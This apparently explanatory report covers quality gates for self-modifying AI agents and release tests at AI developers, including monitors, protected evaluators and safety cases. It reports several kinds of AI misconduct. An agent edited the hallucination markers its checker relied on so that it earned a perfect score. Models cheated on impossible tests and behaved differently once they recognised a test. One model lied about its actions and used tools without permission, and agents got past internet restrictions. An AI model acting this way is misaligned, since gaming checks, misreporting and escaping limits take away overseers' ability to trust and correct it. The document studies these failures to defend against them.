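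Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so tests with more inputs might have caught them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted a barely larger share of patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the older model failed only on code quality with the newer one. The pass rate at a gate based on the tests would therefore have risen substantially.

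Code quality matters for an agent that rewrites itself, because people have to read the code to oversee the agent, and later edits build on it. In other systems, what the tests miss may be how the system treats its users, as with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people.

Unlike human contributors, the agents in the review could not revise their patches after feedback, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so current models may do better.

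### Tests that reject correct work

Adding checks can also do harm, because a test may require something the task didn't specify. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since a flawed test is one reason models keep failing a problem. In a later audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, to be broken.

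OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this happens because programmers write the tests in these benchmarks to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests may therefore require details of that change and fail other solutions that are just as good.

One of the undecided patches in Wang and colleagues' sample fixed an error that occurred when a program saved a figure made with Matplotlib, a plotting library. With the agent's patch, the reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object on which Matplotlib draws, whereas the developers' patch kept the canvas available. The problem description did not specify which behavior was correct. A test that used the canvas after reloading would reject the agent's patch, and a test that ignored the canvas would accept it, but neither result would show whether the patch was correct.

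METR found fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and for only one problem had the tests rejected an acceptable patch. With so few problems, the true share of such problems could be as high as about 16%. The maintainers may also have rejected some patches for poor style, even though a test of behaviour should have passed them.

An over-strict test can cause a gate to reject a correct candidate, or to wrongly count another as a fix because it happens to copy the original developers' choices.

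### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of untested combinations of updates with an example about bank accounts. Anyone in an authorised group may use any account on a list. An update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and one to its memory adds the account BoA to the list, so together they let Bob use BoA.

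| | BoA is not on the list | BoA is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is not in the group | Original version: Bob cannot use BoA | Memory update only: Bob cannot use BoA |
| Bob is in the group | Prompt update only: Bob cannot use BoA | Both updates: Bob can use BoA |

A reviewer might have good reasons to approve each update. Bob may need the accounts already on the list, and the group's existing members may need BoA, but nobody has decided that Bob should have access to BoA.

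Whether a gate catches this fault depends partly on how it combines changes. Self-Harness tests several edits separately and merges those that pass. A gate that works this way would adopt both updates without running them together. Another gate might adopt the prompt update first and then test a candidate that contains both. This candidate has the fault, but the gate will catch it only if a test has Bob ask for BoA. A developer writing tests for a change to the account list has no obvious reason to include that case.

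Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in an agent whose language model stayed fixed. They used existing self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved, to produce updates to its memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each pair of updates and each request, they ran four configurations, one for each cell of the table: the original harness, each update alone, and both together.

A case was eligible only if the original harness was safe and the agent stayed safe and still did its task with each update alone. It counted as a failure if the agent violated a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run showed that the combination caused the violation.

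| Benchmark | Eligible cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also tested sets of three updates in all eight possible configurations. In 18 cases, the agent was safe with each update alone and with every pair but unsafe with all three, so testing only up to pairs would have missed the failure. Fifteen of these were among 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo, and three were among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

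These rates do not measure how common such failures are in practice, and Zhang and colleagues did not intend them to. The AgentDojo requests were all variants of one task, calculating a refund. Every pair of updates combined the same tool update with either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates, so the 157 cases involve at most ten different pairs. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers deliberately chose tools that could have serious consequences, such as one that shuts down a system.

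Some of the failures could also be due to chance, since the paper does not mention repeated runs of the same configuration. An agent that misused a new tool at random in 1.5% of runs would produce about the same failure rate as the one on Agent Security Bench. Inspecting the run records reduces this concern, but repeating each configuration would have given better evidence.

### Too many combinations to test

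Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent's harness has $d$ components, each containing $n$ items, such as stored memories or tools. If a combination includes at most one item from each component, and items from at least two components, the number of combinations is

$$\sum_{k=2}^{d} \binom{d}{k} n^k.$$

For three components this is $3n^2 + n^3$, which comes to 1,300 combinations with ten items in each component and just over a million with 100. Adding one item creates 120 new combinations in the smaller system and 10,200 in the larger one.

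Supporting a claim that a combination fails at most 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, so one update to the smaller system would require 36,000 runs. This total leaves out combinations of several items from the same component, such as two memories.

Software testers use combinatorial testing to cover every pair of settings without trying every combination. Ten updates that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen configurations cover every pair of updates in all four on/off states, and 12 cover every set of three in all eight. If a developer can switch updates off individually, this takes little more testing than checking them one at a time.

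However, a harness can contain two updates without both affecting a particular run. At least one of the six configurations would contain both the Bob and BoA updates, but the tests would miss the fault unless Bob asked for the account during one of them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking combinations while the agent works. Their monitor keeps a map of which memories, instructions and tools might interact. When an update arrives, the monitor searches only the part of the map near the change for new interactions, and a language model discards the implausible ones. If a decision involves every item in a recorded combination, the monitor checks the resulting action before it takes effect.

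On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced the 22 failures to two while checking about a third of the agent's actions. Checking every action left one failure but added 104 seconds per task, compared with 33 for the monitor. SHE, which tests the whole updated harness before adopting it, left six failures. Testing before adoption therefore caught most of these failures but missed those that its test runs did not trigger.

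The monitor used the same definition of a safety violation that the researchers used to count failures, so the experiment shows that the monitor checks at the right moments but gives no evidence that it would detect a harm nobody had defined. The monitor addresses untested combinations but does little about properties that no check covers.

### Measuring the gaps

The most common measure of a test suite is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage shows that the tests never reach some of the code, but high coverage is weaker evidence that they would catch faults, because a test can run a line without checking what it does, as the libtiff scripts did.

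Smith and colleagues' experiment also suggests that coverage is a poor guide to how well tests represent a task. They repeated the repairs with the two suites swapped. Patches guided by the suite that covered every branch did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests had done on the branch-covering suite. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the evaluation suite also changed. But the instructor had chosen inputs to represent the different cases in the requirements, which may matter more than reaching every branch.

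Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly tests exercise an agent's written instructions, which have no branches to count. A developer could instead record which tools, memories and instructions affect the agent during the tests, and which do so in the same run. An unused tool would indicate that the tests lack inputs that require it, and two memories that never appear in the same run would indicate an untested combination.

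Mutation testing can reveal both missing inputs and missing checks. The tester puts small faults into the program, one at a time, and counts how many make at least one test fail. If a fault goes undetected, either no test reached it or no test checked its effect. In libtiff, planting a fault that spoiled images without crashing the program would have exposed the weakness of the tests that checked only the exit code. Soni applies the same idea to safety rules by requiring a release's checker to catch three deliberately broken models. A developer could also delete safety instructions from an agent's prompt one by one and check whether any test fails.

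Some planted changes have no effect on behaviour, so no test can detect them, and a person has to separate them from real gaps in the tests. The method also measures only whether the suite detects the kinds of fault the tester plants. Since testers usually plant one fault at a time, the method provides little information about faults that come from combinations of changes.

### Generating more tests

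A program can generate thousands of test inputs, but the developer still needs to know the correct output for each. If the expected outputs come from the current version of the system, they include its mistakes, so an incomplete fix can still pass.

Generating useful tests for real software is also difficult. Wang and colleagues tried two existing test generators on 133 of the patches. Because of crashes and problems setting up the software, one produced tests for only three patches and the other for 40. None of these tests distinguished an agent's patch from the developers' patch. PatchDiff, which looks specifically for differences between the two, distinguished them in 56 of the 133 cases.

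A gate could use the same method to compare a candidate with the incumbent, which would help find untested inputs on which an edit changes the system's behaviour. But PatchDiff compares each patch with a fix that the developers had accepted, and a self-modifying system has no such reference. The candidate is supposed to differ from the incumbent, so a person or another oracle has to decide which differences are acceptable.

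That decision may be hard, since Wang and colleagues could not judge 51 of their 77 differing patches even with the developers' fix available. Stating each edit's purpose in advance, as AgentDevel requires, would make some cases easier. For example, if an edit should only make searches faster, any change in the list of files a search returns needs an explanation.

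## Systems that alter or recognise their own tests

Even a thorough set of tests gives a worthless result if the candidate can change them. The statistical guarantees of a gate assume a protected evaluator, meaning tests, scoring code and records that the system under test cannot alter. For example, the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance that a useless candidate passes attempt $k$ to $\alpha_k$, but only if the test runs as designed. If such a candidate also has a probability $q$ of changing the evaluator so that it passes, its chance of acceptance can be as high as

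$$q + (1 - q)\,\alpha_k.$$

The levels $\alpha_k$ shrink from one attempt to the next, but nothing makes $q$ shrink. If $q = 1\%$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 useless candidates gets through is 63%, however small the error budget.

### What a change can reach

An agent that passes 90 of 100 tests can raise its score to 100% by deleting the ten it fails or by editing the scoring code. Logs need protection too, because many oracles use them to decide whether a run passed. Records of past decisions also need protection, because lowering the incumbent's stored score makes a worse candidate look like an improvement. Resetting the count of attempts to one restarts the error budget, and deleting the record of a rejection lets the agent resubmit the same candidate until it passes by luck.

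A change can also interfere with its own test by accident, as GenProg's patches to PHP could.

Weakening the evaluator also does longer-lasting damage than an ordinary false acceptance. A gate that lets through one bad tool can still catch the next one, but a weakened evaluator affects every later decision, possibly including whether to undo the change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

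Zhang and colleagues report that, in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents' language model sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool call and its result without calling the tool. This happened when the model's input became very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Sakana AI adds that these invented results stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

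The researchers set the machine the goal of eliminating these hallucinations and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding hallucinations and, if it had avoided them, up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

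The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as code that deleted invented tool results when no tool had run. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the markers with a different kind of record, despite instructions not to change them. The checker then had no markers to find and counted no hallucinations, but the underlying problem remained.

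The researchers could trace the perfect score to this edit because the archive records every change. The score did not reveal the edit, and a gate that relied on the score would have ranked agent 114 above agent 96.

In this experiment, the researchers had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the checker depended on markers that the agent's own code produced, so an edit to that code could alter the result without any change to the checker. Protection therefore has to cover whatever produces the checker's evidence, and the checker shouldn't treat missing evidence as success. The developer could run a known hallucination through each new version's logging code and reject the version if the checker misses it.

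### How often models exploit tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models cheat to pass tests. They altered tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, and told the models to follow the written task and report any conflict. A solution that follows the written task must fail the altered test, so every pass counts as cheating.

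On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On simpler tasks from LiveCodeBench with one wrong result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Cheating was the only way to pass these tasks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the same model cheats when it could succeed honestly. But real test suites also contain faulty tests, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. A gate that requires a perfect score on such a suite would reject honest candidates and accept some that cheat.

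Some precautions greatly reduced cheating. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer it has not seen, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

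Zhong and colleagues also used language models to look for cheating in the records of these runs. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. A search that tries many candidates and discards those caught cheating could still select one whose cheating the monitors missed.

How an evaluator treats cheating can affect the result more than anything else. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

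| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A gate that required a horizon of at least 24 hours would reject the model under the first rule and accept it under the other two. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

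METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry that the model had learned to hide it. For the same reason, a fall in detected cheating between versions of a self-modifying system is not enough to show that the system has become more honest.

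### Recognising a test

A system can also make a test misleading by recognising it and behaving differently. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, possibly because they often misjudged what it was measuring. Recognition can also make a model look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. Written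 reasoning may not reveal all such awareness, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always express it, though Anthropic saw only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. Tests predict behaviour in use only if the system treats the two alike. If it can tell them apart, more tests of the same kind only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely, and that may be better or worse than its behaviour in use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and audits by agents that search for failures.

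### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that keeps the parts it may change separate from the parts that judge it. The editable part is called the genome and contains prompts, tools, skills and the procedure for proposing changes. No agent can write to the kernel, which contains the scoring code, hidden tests, archive and gate. The kernel also records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's reports, which addresses the weakness that agent 114 exposed.

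Before testing a change to the genome, the kernel rejects any edit that touches a protected file or alters more than 12 files. The candidate's score may then fall by at most 0.03 on either the held-in or the held-out tasks, and the candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent. If its score rises by more than 0.3, the change is held until a person reviews it.

The rule of reviewing large gains makes sense because cheating can produce larger gains than honest work. But the incumbent in Ganesan's experiment scored 0.927 out of 1 on the held-in tasks and 1.000 on the held-out tasks. No candidate could have gained more than 0.073, so the rule could never have applied. A fixed threshold is most useful for weak systems, and it misses any cheat that brings only a small gain.

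The gate evaluated only one change that the system had written for itself. The candidate scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, but the gate rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much as the incumbent. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how well these protections stop a system from tampering with its own gate.

Agents also cheated on ordinary research problems, where they tried to improve on earlier solutions. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but eight of those owed some or all of their gain to scoring flaws that Ganesan later fixed. Agents exploited lenient scoring in four incidents, usually within a single iteration. In two of them, the agents mentioned the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so reading those reports was an easy way to detect cheating.

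Ganesan credits hidden tests and deliberate attempts to fool the scoring code with keeping the results reliable, but admits that two of the private test sets were exploitable for a full iteration. Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to fit its work to particular cases, but they don't help if they share a faulty scoring rule with the public tests, because the same exploit will work on both. Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden tests or escape the sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for one.

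In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gives the agent much more freedom, letting it rewrite any part of its harness except the interface that calls the model, runs commands and records what happens. A new version only has to pass engineering checks, such as a size limit and a trial run. One model's final harness scored below its starting harness.

Xu focuses on protecting the measurements. The grading tests are added to the environment only after the agent has finished. A script then scans the run records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents investigate what it flags. These investigations did not confirm any cheating, which is encouraging, but the checks may have missed some, as the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* did.

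### Who may change the tests

Protecting an evaluator from changes also preserves its mistakes. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent chose a problem and wrote its scoring program, which the kernel and a second agent checked before the search began. The aim was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. But the score was reversed, so a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record of 180 scored 0.455. The kernel had checked that the program calculated the right values but not that better solutions scored higher. No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, but the system would have treated one as a regression.

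Fixed tests become less informative with repeated use, even when they are correct and nobody tampers with them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, mainly at the University of Cambridge, argue that a self-improving agent can only become as good as the test that scores it. In their experiments with a fixed evaluation, long searches stalled because the strongest candidates all scored about the same. But if the agent can edit the tests, making them easier may be the quickest way to raise its score.

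*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, or HASE (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent edit parts of its local evaluator under strict conditions. This evaluator scores the agent's work frequently. At intervals, an outside evaluator that the agent cannot edit checks selected solutions. Luo and colleagues assume that this second evaluator is always right. If the two disagree about a solution, the system adds it to a "mismatch set".

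The agent earns a reward for editing the local evaluator only when that evaluator disagrees with the outside evaluator, and the reward depends on how much the edit improves agreement on the mismatched cases. An edit takes effect only if it resolves more mismatches without breaking a separate set of regression cases. Without the regression cases, an edit that made the local evaluator reject everything could be accepted, because it would agree with the outside evaluator on every bad solution.

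In one experiment, the agent had to pack circles into a square, but the local evaluator did not check whether the circles overlapped or extended beyond the square. An invalid solution scored 35.46 on the local evaluator and 0 on the external one. After the agent added the missing checks, both evaluators scored its best solution at 2.607. The agent later exploited an overlap tolerance that was still too loose, and another edit corrected this. The final valid score was 2.636, which matched the best result known to Luo and colleagues.

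In another experiment, on placing points in a triangle, an invalid solution scored 0.027, below the valid 0.036 the system eventually reached. HASE caught both this case and the score of 35.46. A review of suspiciously large gains would have caught the 35.46 but might have missed the 0.027.

An outside evaluator can check geometry exactly, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an agent's behaviour is safe. Luo and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed in a finance task because they consider some evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically. They also note that agreement covers only the cases seen so far. A flaw that no checked solution has exploited will remain.

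The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, tests its own evaluators. These include AI agents, such as reviewers of research papers, which the system develops alongside the agents they judge. Each evaluator stays fixed until a checkpoint, where it competes with challengers on an "anchor", a fixed set of real examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if the lower confidence bound on its accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's, so a lucky result on a few examples is less likely to be enough.

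The system then erases every score from the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking. The gaps between checkpoints double as the search continues, which limits how much rescoring the system does and how often it reuses the anchor. A search of 1,000 evaluations has ten checkpoints, and a search of a million has 20.

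At a similar search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from a writer developed this way and 21.8% from one developed under a fixed evaluator. These results come from short searches, and one of the four reviewers came from the new system. Acceptance by AI reviewers is also weak evidence that the papers are better, since Iacob and colleagues found that such reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones.

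The anchor stops the evaluators from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits them to what its examples can measure. If no example involves a particular harm, a new evaluator could be worse at detecting that harm and still be chosen. Someone outside the loop has to notice that examples are missing and add them, and the agent being judged must not be able to add them itself.

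## Release tests at AI developers

In most of the experiments described so far, a program applied the gate's rule and nobody looked at the candidate before it replaced the old version. At commercial developers, people choose what to train, read the test results and decide whether the new model replaces the old one. They can release a model that failed the tests or hold back one that passed.

These releases still bear on self-modification, because models now do much of the work on their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates, using its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, a figure cited in a dispute that the blogger thezvi covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But writing code for a successor is different from approving it,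 so commercial releases are direct evidence of how tests and rollbacks perform under human supervision and only indirect evidence about a loop that approves its own changes.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

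The update combined several changes that OpenAI had first tested separately, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

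This resembles the pairs of updates that are safe alone but unsafe together, except that OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but did not test it for sycophancy.

OpenAI put the candidate update through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to stop releases. Finally, an A/B test gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those who got the update seemed to like it.

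In the fourth check, experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and its expert testers' vague unease about the model. It launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In Willison's (2025) view, OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers.

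The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of votes. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief trial also collects only short-term feedback, so it doesn't capture those changes either.

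OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. By then, a service with 500 million weekly users had been running the faulty version for several days, and the rollback could not undo the advice users had already received.

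OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' judgement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published earlier in the same month, required safeguards before the release of any model with a high capability in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, but until then the company had no comparable rule for a model's personality.

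### Three faults outside the model

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights don't change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs Claude, all of which reached users in August 2025.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or make obvious errors in code.

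The third began in August 2025, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 because the code for choosing the next token sometimes dropped the most probable one. They had fixed what they believed was the underlying cause, but removing the workaround exposed another bug. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, only with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The symptoms could change when an engineer switched on debugging tools. A regression test for the December fault could therefore have passed while the new code failed in another way.

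Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system, and releases changes to small "canary" groups of users first. It says these precautions failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault in one step need not change the final result. It also says that the evaluations were noisy, that each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

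The noise alone would have made the routing error very hard to find. If one request in 125 fails outright, the score on a benchmark with one request per task falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. Based on figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, a developer would need about 56 full runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small on SWE-bench Verified.

Counting individual failures would work better, provided the tests went through the same routing as users' requests. If each request were routed independently, 300 tests would have about a 91% chance of including at least one misrouted request. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to follow it. In the extreme case where all 300 tests follow the first, the chance is only 0.8%. Sticky routing also gave some users a much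 worse experience than the average. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Rare faults are also hard to detect with a canary group, because a few bad answers among a small number of users look like ordinary complaints. Anthropic says it could not distinguish the first reports from normal variation, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Engineers reversed the faulty server setting on 2 September, eight days after introducing it. They released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, six weeks after the error began.

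Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. This is similar to mutation testing, but with real faults instead of planted ones. Anthropic also plans to run quality tests continuously on the live system. These matter more for the routing error, because a test on a correctly configured server would never have detected it.

### A release that failed its tests

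In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched less than a month before. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

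As with the GPT-4o update, a model's behaviour had got worse, but this time OpenAI had tests for that behaviour and acted on the results. This fits its 2025 promise to let such faults block a launch, but OpenAI might have held the model back without the promise. It was under heavy pressure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Jain, as quoted by thezvi, gives the direction of the two changes but not their size, so an outsider cannot tell whether the decision was close.

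OpenAI's loss from stopping the release was limited, because it kept the base model and hoped to train later versions of GPT-6 from it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

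In the same month as the cancellation, OpenAI paused training and other work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access.

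### Permission to continue training

A release gate comes too late to stop an agent from escaping its restrictions during training, so developers can put a gate before training. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess its models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls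 them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The argument has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, set limits on how much a model can recognize tests before training is blocked, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. If staff do not respond to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

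卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's rules for approving a training run. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument for the run and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later discovers a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. After a serious incident, it must publish its findings.

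Giving each reviewer a veto makes the gate stricter, but how much stricter depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each would overlook one dangerous run in ten. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous run in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all rely on the same document and it omits the danger, about one in ten could still get through. The dissenting report is meant to reduce this problem, and may improve safety more than another veto would. Adding vetoes also blocks more safe runs. If each reviewer would wrongly stop one safe run in ten, three independent reviewers would stop 27% of them.

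Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety cases can simply carry over from engineering. A safety case starts with a boundary around the system and a specification of its operating conditions. Long argues that applying such methods to highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions. The September incident illustrates part of the difficulty, since an argument that assumes no internet access provides little assurance about an agent that finds a way online.

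The proposal covered only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it knows least then about how the model will behave. At later stages the model has more access, so its good behavior matters more. These reviews extend staged release to the period before any customer sees the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

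### A gate with fixed thresholds

Smaller developers can automate more of the release decision. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant built from several language-model agents. The gate ran 38 evaluations across more than 20 internal releases over four weeks, while its set of test conversations grew from 59 to 133.

A new version goes forward if it meets every target. The gate immediately rejects a version that falls below 70% of any target. If a version misses a target but reaches at least 70% of every one, an engineer decides whether it goes forward.

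| Measure | Needed to go forward | Rejected at once below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept during longer research conversations | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Sources given where the task requires them | 80% | 56% |

The fifth condition is that 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds. Each measure has its own threshold, so a gain on one cannot offset a failure on another. But because the same 70% rule applies to every measure, a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to an engineer for a decision instead of being rejected outright.

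The thresholds also allow a good deal of regression. The assistant completed about 92% to 95% of its tasks before the study, so a new version could lose 12 points and still go forward. The gate does not compare the new version with the current one case by case. Because Maiorano kept adding harder conversations, a falling success rate could mean a worse assistant or a harder test. Running the current version on each new set as well would distinguish these two causes.

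The gate flagged two versions for outright rejection, both early in the study, because they failed to give sources. They met all the other thresholds, so a gate without that measure would have let them through. This shows only which measure triggered the rejection flags, because the comparison includes no independent evidence about users. Maiorano nevertheless treats it as confirmation that the two versions were severe regressions.

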